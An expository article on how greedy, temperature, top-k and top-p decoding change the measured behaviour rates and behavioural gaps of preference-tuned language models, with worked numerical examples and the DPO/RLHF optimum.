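# Greedy versus sampled decoding when measuring the behaviour of preference-tuned language models

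## Decoding rules, preference tuning and behaviour rates

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a decoding rule uses those probabilities to choose the text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampled decoding draws each token at random according to its probability. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, researchers usually generate text from the model before and after fine-tuning and count how often some behaviour occurs. That count depends on the decoding rule, sometimes so strongly that the same fine-tuning seems to have a large effect under one rule and none under the other.

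The measured effect of preference tuning can depend on the decoding rule. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang et al., 2024) compared Llama2-7B, which Meta trained only to predict text, with Llama2-7B-Chat, which Meta fine-tuned for conversation, partly on human judgements of which response is better. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming problems, the two models solved 17.8% and 17.2% of the problems under greedy decoding, so the tuning seems not to have improved programming. When each token was instead drawn at random from the five most probable, the scores were 10.2% and 16.0%, more than 50% higher for the tuned model.

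Sampling can also shrink the gap between a base model and its tuned version. Mistral-7B solved 36.4% of the same problems under greedy decoding, and its instruction-tuned version solved 29.0%. When tokens were drawn at random from a short list of probable ones, using the list length that scored best for each model, the rates were 28.0% and 27.4%.

Neither pair isolates the effect of preference tuning. Meta's chat model was also fine-tuned on example conversations, Mistral's tuned model is instruction-tuned, and Shi and colleagues gave the base and tuned models different prompts on some of their benchmarks. But these confounds are the same in both rows of each comparison, so they cannot explain why the difference depends on the decoding method.

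### From logits to text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that are positive and add up to 1:

$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable.

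A whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gets its probability from multiplication, one factor per token, each conditional on everything before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Random sampling may therefore almost never produce even the most probable response to a prompt, and most behaviours worth measuring (a refusal, a false claim, a working program) are spread over many different responses.

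Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest probability, appends it to the text and repeats. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, calls it myopic, because choosing the most probable token at each step need not produce the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each full text has probability 0.30. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that full text has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A, so it misses the most probable text, which starts with B.

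Greedy decoding can also get stuck in repetition, because a probable token, once in the text, may make its own repetition more probable still. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reports greedy and sampled accuracy for the same models, which were trained for mathematics. The two averages were within 1.7 points of each other for models built on Qwen2.5-Math, but 12 to 18 points apart for those built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill, because greedy decoding caused endless repetition. The training rewarded correct answers, so this is not evidence about preference tuning, but it shows that the decoding rule still matters a good deal for some recent models and hardly at all for others.

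Sampled decoding draws the next token at random. If the draws use the model's probabilities exactly as they are, each full response appears with exactly the probability that the product above gives it. Most users rescale first. Temperature, written $T$, divides every logit before the softmax:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Setting $T = 1$ leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures sharpen it, higher temperatures flatten it, and as $T$ approaches 0 all the probability moves to the top token. Greedy decoding is therefore also called temperature 0. The formula would divide by zero at that value, so software picks the most probable token instead.

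Two further rules remove improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so it keeps few tokens when the model's distribution is concentrated and many when it is spread out. Without a cutoff, small risks accumulate. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and every token after it is conditioned on that mistake.

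Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, which is enough to compare the rules:

| Decoding rule | Token a (logit 3) | Token b (logit 2) | Token c (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Top-k, k = 2, T = 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
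| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the behaviour of interest starts with token b. In 100 draws, b would appear about 26 times at $T = 1$, about 12 times at $T = 0.5$, and never under greedy decoding. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps a and b, as top-k does here. With $p = 0.7$ it keeps only a, which makes it equivalent to greedy decoding.

Temperature never changes the order of the candidates for a single next token, but it can change the order of whole responses. In the example with A and B, the text that begins with B is the most probable one at $T = 1$, with 0.36 against 0.30 for each of the two that begin with A. At $T = 0.5$, A becomes more likely as the first token, so the text that begins with B drops to 0.30 while the two that begin with A rise to 0.35 each. Sampling at a low temperature is therefore a compromise between the model's distribution over responses and its greedy path,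 and it reproduces neither.

Some variation between runs remains even at temperature 0. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) attributes this to floating-point effects on graphics processors, because tiny rounding differences can decide between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. For some models, evaluators cannot request greedy decoding. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, repeated their measurements on ten models, nine of which offer no temperature control.

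### What preference tuning optimises

A model trained on human text reproduces human errors about as often as people make them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Preference tuning, which fine-tunes a model on judgements of which of two responses is better, is one way to change these frequencies.

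The data consist of triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The usual assumption about where the judgements come from is the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x, y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

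Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements in two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict them. They then train the language model $\pi$ to produce responses with high predicted reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which the tuning starts:

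$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The expectation is over prompts and over responses sampled from the model being trained. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model could collapse onto a few high-reward answers. Both terms of the objective are averages over sampled responses, so neither treats the greedy output differently from any other response.

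Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. It adjusts the language model directly on the pairs. Write $s(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, which compares the model in training with the frozen reference model:

$$s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

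where the expectation is the average over the training pairs. At the start the two models are identical, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for every pair. Say that training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The two log-ratios now differ by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss for this pair falls only to 0.63; with $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to 0.41. A small $\beta$ thus means that the model has to move a long way from the reference before the loss is satisfied, and a large $\beta$ that a modest shift is enough. In the RLHF objective $\beta$ has the same role, as the price of moving away.

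The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. The calculation above therefore gives the same result whether the preferred response started out as the more probable of the two or as a rare one. If the preferred response began at a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one at 0.08, doubling the first and halving the second gives 0.002 and 0.04, so the rejected response is still twenty times as probable.

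### Behaviour rate and behavioural gap

A behaviour rate is the share of outputs that show a given behaviour, over a stated set of prompts and under a stated decoding rule. Under greedy decoding, rounding effects aside, each prompt has one output and contributes either 0 or 1. Under sampling each prompt contributes a probability, which an evaluator estimates by drawing several responses. The behavioural gap is the tuned model's behaviour rate minus the reference model's, under the same decoding rule. For the Llama 2 pair, with the base model standing in for the reference and a correct program as the behaviour, Shi and colleagues' MBPP results give these gaps:

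| Decoding rule | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-Chat | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17.8% | 17.2% | −0.6 |
| Sampling, T = 0.3 | 17.2% | 20.0% | +2.8 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 14.8% | 17.6% | +2.8 |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 10.2% | 16.0% | +5.8 |

The Llama 2 base model loses more than 7 points when top-k sampling replaces greedy decoding, while the chat model loses about 1. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the chat model's greater confidence. On MBPP, the average entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads, was 1.21 for the base model and 0.39 for the chat model, so sampling from the chat model less often picks a token other than the most likely one. The pattern also appears in Llama 3. On the same benchmark, Llama-3-8B and its tuned version differ by 6.4 points under greedy decoding and by 19 under top-k sampling with $k = 20$.

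The effect of temperature also depends on what is measured. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compared several tuning methods, including DPO, at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. The higher temperature made responses clearly more diverse for every method but did not necessarily weaken the models' safeguards. The paper suggests that overconfidence after tuning can greatly reduce temperature's effect on performance.

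Two models with no gap between them under greedy decoding can still behave differently under sampling. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) contains a small example, constructed for a proof about training losses. A question has three possible answers, two correct and one wrong. One model gives each correct answer probability 1/2. Another gives the correct answers 5/8 and 1/8, and the wrong one 1/4. Greedy decoding always returns a correct answer from both models, but under sampling at $T = 1$ the first is never wrong and the second is wrong a quarter of the time.

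### Probability change and preference change

A behavioural gap may involve two kinds of change. A probability change is any change in the probability of a behaviour. A preference change, or rank flip, occurs when the less probable of two competing responses becomes the more probable one. Every rank flip involves a probability change, but a probability can change greatly without a rank flip.

Take a user who states something false and asks whether it is right, and suppose the model can answer only "Yes" or "No", each a single token. The behaviour to measure is the correction, "No". The figures are invented:

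| Model | P("Yes") | P("No") | Rate of "No", sampled at T = 1 | Rate of "No", greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% | 0% |
| Tuned, version 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 45% | 0% |
| Tuned, version 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 55% | 100% |

Version 1 raises the rate of corrections by 25 percentage points, more than doubling it, but does not change the model's preferred response, so under greedy evaluation the tuning would appear to have failed. Version 2's rate is only 10 points higher than Version 1's, but because it is above 50%, the same evaluation would make the tuning appear completely successful.

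With single-token answers, the greedy output is the higher-ranked response. With longer responses the two can differ, as in the example with the text beginning with B, so a change in the greedy output suggests but doesn't prove that the preference between whole responses has changed.

"Preference" here means the model's ranking of responses by probability, not what the model wants or what annotators preferred in the training data. An annotator may prefer "No", and tuning on that judgement may raise the probability of "No" but still leave "Yes" as the model's most probable response.

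Large probability changes do occur without a rank flip in real models, at least at the level of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, looking only at positions where their next-token distributions differed strongly. At around 30% of these positions, both models had the same top token, so greedy decoding would pick the same token from both given the same preceding text. At the other 70%, the top token changed, usually to one the base model had ranked second or third. Overall, more than 80% of the tuned model's top tokens had been among the base model's top three. The training used verifiable rewards and no preference data, so the proportions may well differ for RLHF or DPO.

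## How one change in probability produces different measured gaps

Consider a behaviour that depends on one choice between two tokens, such as the "Yes" or "No" in the example above. Let $p$ be the probability of the token that leads to the behaviour. Under sampling at $T = 1$, the expected behaviour rate over $n$ prompts is the average of their values of $p$. Under greedy decoding, a prompt counts fully if its $p$ is above one half and otherwise not at all:

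$$R_{\text{sampled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p_i, \qquad R_{\text{greedy}} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } p_i > 1/2}{n}$$

The sampled gap between a tuned model and its reference is therefore the average change in $p$. The greedy gap is the share of prompts whose $p$ rises above one half, minus the share whose $p$ falls below it. A move from 0.49 to 0.51 adds as much to the greedy gap as a move from 0 to 1, while a move from 0.51 to 0.99 adds nothing.

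On any single prompt, the greedy and sampled rates differ by $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is smaller. If a model is nearly certain on most prompts, the decoding rule hardly matters. This fits the Llama 2 results above, where sampling reduced the performance of the more confident chat model much less than that of the base model.

Other temperatures need one more step. Write $z_1$ for the logit of the token that leads to the behaviour and $z_0$ for the logit of the other token. With only two options the softmax reduces to the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley–Terry model, and inverting it gives the log-odds of the behaviour:

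$$p = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_0}} = \sigma(z_1 - z_0), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_1 - z_0$$

Temperature divides this difference by $T$:

$$p_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}\right) = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this equals $p$. As $T$ approaches 0, it approaches the greedy result, 0 or 1, unless $p$ is exactly one half, in which case it stays at one half at every temperature.

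### One hundred prompts

In this invented example, an evaluation has 100 prompts in three groups, and tuning raises the probability of the behaviour in all of them.

| Group | Prompts | p, reference | p, tuned | Adds to sampled gap (points) | Adds to greedy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 15.0 | 0 |
| Middle | 20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 20 |
| High | 30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 10.5 | 0 |

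Under sampling at $T = 1$, the reference model shows the behaviour in 32% of responses ($50 \times 0.10 + 20 \times 0.45 + 30 \times 0.60 = 32$ out of 100) and the tuned model in 59.5%. Under greedy decoding the rates are 30% and 50%.

The sampled gap of 27.5 points and the greedy gap of 20 points come mostly from different prompts. The middle group accounts for the whole greedy gap but only 2 points of the sampled gap, and it moved least in both probability and log-odds. Greedy decoding shows no change in the low group, where the behaviour became four times as frequent.

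The two gaps can have opposite signs. Suppose the changes in the low and high groups are reversed, so that the low group falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and the high group from 0.95 to 0.60, while the middle group changes as before. The sampled rate then falls from 57.5% to 34%, but the greedy rate still rises from 30% to 50%. An evaluator who used only greedy decoding would report that tuning had made the behaviour more common.

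### Lower temperatures

One might expect a temperature between 0 and 1 to give a gap between the greedy gap and the sampled one. Applying the formula for $p_T$ to the original example gives something less tidy (rounding accounts for differences of 0.1):

| Decoding rule | Reference | Tuned | Gap (points) | From low group | From middle group | From high group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 32.0% | 59.5% | 27.5 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 10.5 |
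| T = 0.5 | 29.4% | 57.3% | 27.9 | 14.8 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| T = 0.25 | 31.2% | 52.1% | 20.8 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| T = 0.1 | 31.9% | 48.5% | 16.6 | 0.9 | 15.3 | 0.5 |
| Greedy | 30.0% | 50.0% | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Halving the temperature leaves the total gap almost unchanged, because the middle group's contribution doubles while the other two shrink. At $T = 0.1$ the gap is smaller than under either greedy decoding or plain sampling, because the low and high groups contribute almost nothing and the middle group contributes less than its full 20 points.

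Whether a lower temperature enlarges or shrinks a gap depends on where the probabilities lie. Differentiating $p_T$ with respect to $p$ gives the factor by which temperature multiplies a small change:

$$\frac{dp_T}{dp} = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{p_T\,(1-p_T)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

At $p = 1/2$ the factor is $1/T$, so $T = 0.5$ doubles the change. At that temperature the factor is above 1 when $p is between about 0.26 and 0.74, and below 1 outside that range. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 grows from 10 percentage points to nearly 20. A rise from 0.02 to 0.10 shrinks from 8 points to 1.2, though most people would want to know about it if the behaviour were harmful.

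Gaps shrink in this way in real models too. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and tested it before and after on 200 competition mathematics problems from MATH500, with four answers per problem. At $T = 1$, training raised accuracy from 65.5% to 84.0%, a gap of 18.5 points. At $T = 0.25$, it raised accuracy from 82.0% to 85.5%, a gap of 3.5 points, not much more than the standard error of about 2.9 points they report for such differences. The gap shrank because the lower temperature raised the untrained model's score by 16.5 points and the trained model's by only 1.5. The gaps on two other mathematics benchmarks also shrank, from 8.3 to 3.4 points and from 7.5 to 2.5.

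The training taught the model to give the answers to which it already assigned the highest probability, so it was not preference tuning. A low temperature has part of the same effect without any training, so the smaller gap is unsurprising. A method that moves probability towards answers that were unlikely under the reference model may not follow the same pattern.

In these results a low temperature helps the untrained model a great deal, even though the model gets a fair number of problems wrong at $T = 1$. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues point out that a correct answer can be more probable than any single wrong one while the wrong ones together hold more probability. Suppose the correct answer is one token with probability 0.30, and 70 wrong answers have probability 0.01 each. Sampling gives the correct answer 30% of the time at $T = 1$ and 93% of the time at $T = 0.5$, and greedy decoding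 always gives it. The formula for $p_T$ holds only for two options, and applying it to 0.30 would have predicted 16% at $T = 0.5$. With more than two options, one half is no longer the threshold, and whether greedy decoding produces a behaviour can depend on how its competitors divide their probability.

### Behaviours with many wordings

In a longer response, a behaviour can usually be worded in many ways. The probability of a next token is the total probability of all full responses that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by the total probability of all full responses that begin with the text so far. At each position, greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability, so it compares groups of responses that share an opening, not individual responses or behaviours.

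As in the earlier example, a user states something false and asks whether it is right, but the model can now begin its reply in four ways. Each continuation below stands for a single further token.

| First token | Continuation | Probability of the full response | Corrects the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (0.40) | agrees (0.90) | 0.36 | no |
| "Yes" (0.40) | "but", then an objection (0.10) | 0.04 | yes |
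| "No" (0.25) | corrects (1.00) | 0.25 | yes |
| "Actually" (0.20) | corrects (0.90) | 0.18 | yes |
| "Actually" (0.20) | agrees (0.10) | 0.02 | no |
| "Not" (0.15) | "quite", then a correction (1.00) | 0.15 | yes |

The corrections have a total probability of 0.62, so 62% of sampled responses correct the user. Greedy decoding produces the most probable single response, a plain agreement that starts with "Yes" and has probability 0.36. It misses the majority behaviour because the corrections' probability is split among four openings, none of which is more probable than "Yes".

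This model could be tuned in either of two ways. Tuning A moves 10 percentage points of probability from "Yes" to "No". Tuning B takes 12 points from "Yes" and divides them between "Actually" and "Not". Neither changes what follows each first token.

| Model | "Yes" | "No" | "Actually" | "Not" | Corrections, T = 1 | Corrections, T = 0.5 | Corrections, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 62.0% | 44.4% | 0% |
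| Tuning A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 71.0% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Tuning B | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 72.4% | 68.9% | 0% |

B raises the rate of corrections slightly more than A does at both temperatures, yet on this prompt A gets the maximum score under greedy decoding and B gets zero. A behaviour that scores zero under greedy decoding can even occur in most sampled responses.

In the reference model's row, halving the temperature lowers the rate of corrections from 62% to 44%. The two-way formula would have predicted a rise to 73%, because 62% is above one half. The rate falls because temperature acts on the first token, where "Yes" is the most likely choice, so halving the temperature makes "Yes" more likely.

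*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) distinguishes low-temperature sampling from sharpening whole responses, which means raising the probability of each one to a power and rescaling. It calls treating the two as the same a common misconception. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the responses that share an opening, then raises the sum to the power $1/T$. Sharpening raises each response's probability to that power before adding. Low-temperature sampling therefore favours openings with many improbable continuations, while sharpening favours openings with a few probable ones.

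A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), proves that the two distributions can be almost disjoint even for texts of two tokens. To illustrate its construction with numbers, suppose one first token has probability 0.25 and a single certain continuation, while the other has probability 0.75 and 100 equally likely continuations. At $T = 0.5$, low-temperature sampling starts with the more likely token 90% of the time. Squaring the probability of every whole response and rescaling would reduce that to 8%.

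Greedy decoding also picks the second token, even though each response that starts with it has a probability of only 0.0075, while the single alternative response has a probability of 0.25. Greedy decoding can therefore produce a behaviour that has a hundred wordings, if those wordings share their opening and diverge later. In the example with corrections, the wordings diverged at the first token, so greedy decoding did not produce the behaviour. Two behaviours with the same total probability can get opposite greedy results just because their wordings diverge at different positions.

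Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response when a single response has a probability above one half. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so each token probability is at least as large as the product. If the product is above one half, so is the probability of each token in the response. No other token can be more probable at any step, so greedy decoding selects each token in that response.

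The guarantee fails when the response's probability is one half or below, as in the earlier example with A and B. Few long responses have a probability above one half, because the tokens of a 100-token response would need a geometric mean probability of at least 0.993. An evaluator cannot simply look up the most probable response instead, since Huang and colleagues show that finding it is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method is fast for every model and prompt. The guarantee also applies only to a single response, not to a behaviour, as the 62% of corrections showed.

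A response's total probability does not determine whether greedy decoding produces it. Two ten-token responses can each have a total probability of about 0.35, so that sampling produces them about equally often. If every token in the first has probability 0.9, greedy decoding produces that response. If nine tokens in the second have probability 0.99 and one has 0.38, greedy decoding produces a different response whenever another token at that step has a probability above 0.38.

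*Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) states this as a theorem: for a fixed total probability, greedy decoding is most likely to recover a given text when the confidence is the same at every step. The theorem assumes that each step succeeds independently of the others, and Yao's experiments use a diffusion language model, which can fill in tokens in any order. The weak-step argument requires neither independence nor a diffusion model, and it also applies to text written from left to right.

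### Early commitment

In the example with corrections, the chance of a correction is 62% before the model samples the first token. It falls to 10% if that token is "Yes" and rises to 100% if it is "No". This is an example of early commitment, which here means that a single token makes the rest of a behaviour likely or unlikely.

Researchers can find such tokens by stopping a response partway and sampling many continuations. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this on seven tasks in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* and found many tokens, including some punctuation marks, at which a different draw led to a very different outcome.

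*Forking Fast*, a follow-up by Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), measured the pattern more finely. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct reason through 100 multiple-choice questions under greedy decoding. At every position along the greedy path, they took each possible next token with a probability of at least 0.05, sampled 200 continuations from it at $T = 1$, and recorded the final answers. The distribution of final answers stays flat or drifts slowly for long stretches, then changes sharply at forks, sometimes within one token. With 20 samples per position, the curves look jagged, mostly because of sampling noise. For a question with 1,000 samples per position, only the real forks remain. The data cover multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, so how sharply open-ended behaviours fork is still unknown.

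When a behaviour depends mainly on which of two branches the model takes at one token, the threshold effect for the whole response reduces to a threshold at that token, however long the response is. Suppose the model takes the first branch with probability $q$, and the behaviour follows 95% of the time on that branch and 5% of the time on the other. The behaviour's overall probability is then $0.05 + 0.90q$. If tuning raises $q$ from 0.45 to 0.55, the sampled rate rises from 45.5% to 54.5%, while the greedy response switches to the first branch and all the text after that token changes. A reader who compares the greedy responses from before and after tuning may well conclude that the tuning changed the model thoroughly.

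Developers sometimes target such forks directly in preference tuning. According to *Reasoning with Sampling*, Phi-4's developers searched for tokens that strongly change the chance of a correct final answer and built DPO training pairs from them.

Other behaviours can start at many points in a response. Suppose a response has ten sentences, and at the start of each one the model has a 7% chance of choosing a token that commits it to the behaviour, if it has not already done so. The behaviour then appears in $1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 52\%$ of sampled responses. Greedy decoding never produces it, because another token is more likely at the start of every sentence. At $T = 0.5$, the chance per sentence drops to about 0.6% and the rate over ten sentences to about 5%.

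If tuning halves the chance per sentence to 3.5%, the sampled rate at $T = 1$ falls by 22 points to 30%. The drop is only about 4 points at $T = 0.5$, and zero under greedy decoding. Sampled and greedy rates differ more when responses are longer. With 30 sentences and a 7% chance at each, 89% of sampled responses show the behaviour, while the greedy response still does not.

### Truncation and rare behaviours

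Top-p and top-k sampling set the probabilities of some tokens to exactly zero, so a rare behaviour that depends on those tokens will not appear however many samples the evaluator draws.

For a choice between two tokens, greedy decoding has one threshold, at one half, while top-p sampling with a cutoff $c$ above one half has two, at $1 - c$ and $c$. If the behaviour's probability is $1 - c$ or less, the other token alone reaches the cutoff and the behaviour never appears. If the probability is $c$ or more, the behaviour always appears. Between the two thresholds, top-p sampling leaves the probability unchanged.

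With $c = 0.8$ in the 100-prompt example, the reference model never shows the behaviour in the low group, where its probability was 0.10, and the tuned model always shows it in the high group. The reference model's rate is then 27% and the tuned model's is 61%, so the gap grows from 27.5 points to 34. Truncation can also hide a gap. If tuning triples a behaviour's probability from 0.05 to 0.15, the measured rate is zero both before and after.

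Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, and Aboulalaâ notes that it can discard reasonable ones when there are many. This lowers the rate of behaviours that can begin with many different tokens. Suppose one token has probability 0.70 and thirty others have 0.01 each, and only those thirty begin the behaviour. The behaviour's rate is 30% without truncation, 21% with $k = 20$, and 5% with $k = 5$. Truncation slightly raises the rate of a behaviour whose opening token is kept.

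Researchers who want to study the model's own distribution therefore switch truncation off. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, disabled top-p, top-k and repetition penalties for this reason. Someone who wants to know what users will see needs to leave truncation on. Aboulalaâ reports that DeepSeek documents $T = 0.6$ and a top-p cutoff of 0.95 for its model, and that software conventionally applies the temperature first. With these settings, a behaviour that depends on one two-way choice survives the cutoff only if its probability is still above 5% after the temperature is applied, which requires an original probability above about 14.6%. A behaviour with an original probability of 0.14, about one response in seven under plain sampling, would never appear.

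A toy model of conversations brings several of these effects together. Its training data contain ten ordinary statements, A to J, and an unusual one, K. A conversation opens with an ordinary statement. In 90% of the data the first reply repeats it, and every later turn is then one of the ten ordinary statements at random. In the other 10% the first reply is K, and every later turn is K as well. One can call the K reply strategic: it is an unlikely first move, but it makes everything after it perfectly predictable. A model that learns these frequencies exactly, and then writes the rest of the conversation itself, behaves as follows:

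| Decoding rule | Conversations that take the K strategy |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 10% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Top-k, k = 2, T = 1 | 10% |
| T = 0.6, then top-p with cutoff 0.95 | 0% |
| Beam search, two beams, at least two turns | 100% |

Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step, here two, and returns the one with the highest total probability. Over two turns, the K conversation has a probability of 0.1, while each ordinary one has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Over five turns, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.00009. The model's most probable conversation therefore uses the strategy that greedy decoding never shows.

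## When preference tuning changes the model's top response

The examples so far assumed that tuning changes a probability by some amount. The RLHF objective determines how large that change would be if training fully optimized it, and therefore when an unlikely response would overtake a likely one. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum.

### The tuned odds

For a single prompt, both parts of the objective are averages over responses sampled from $\pi$, so they combine into one:

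$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominators on the right are positive, but over all responses they do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum, $Z(x)$, gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

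The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from this formula. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that, under exact optimisation, DPO and RLHF give the same policy and the same choice at temperature 0.

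Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because the sum runs over every possible response. It cancels, however, when one response's probability is divided by another's. What remains is the reference model's odds times $e^{(r_w - r_l)/\beta}$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the better and the worse response. Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model $\alpha = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, so $e^{r_w - r_l} = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state the result:

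$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Sampling at temperature $\beta$ raises the odds between two options to the power $1/\beta$. The odds at the optimum are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, with the raters' odds sharpened as if by sampling at temperature $\beta$.

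Write $c = \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big)$ for the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the worse response. The tuned model gives the better response the higher probability when

$$\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} > \beta c$$

If $c$ is positive, this is the condition for a rank flip. Suppose the reference odds are 1 to 20 against the better response, and 70% of raters prefer it. The raters' odds are 2.33, and the outcome depends on $\beta$:

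| β | Factor | Tuned odds | Share of the better response among the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (reference) | – | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1 to 8.6 | 10.4% |
| 0.3 | 16.9 | 1 to 1.2 | 45.7% |
| 0.25 | 29.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 59.7% |
| 0.1 | 4,783 | 239 to 1 | 99.6% |

The ranking flips when $\beta$ is below about 0.28. At $\beta = 1$ the ranking stays the same, but the better response becomes more than twice as common. If these were the only two responses, each a single token, greedy decoding would show no effect of tuning at $\beta = 1$ or 0.3 and a complete reversal at 0.25.

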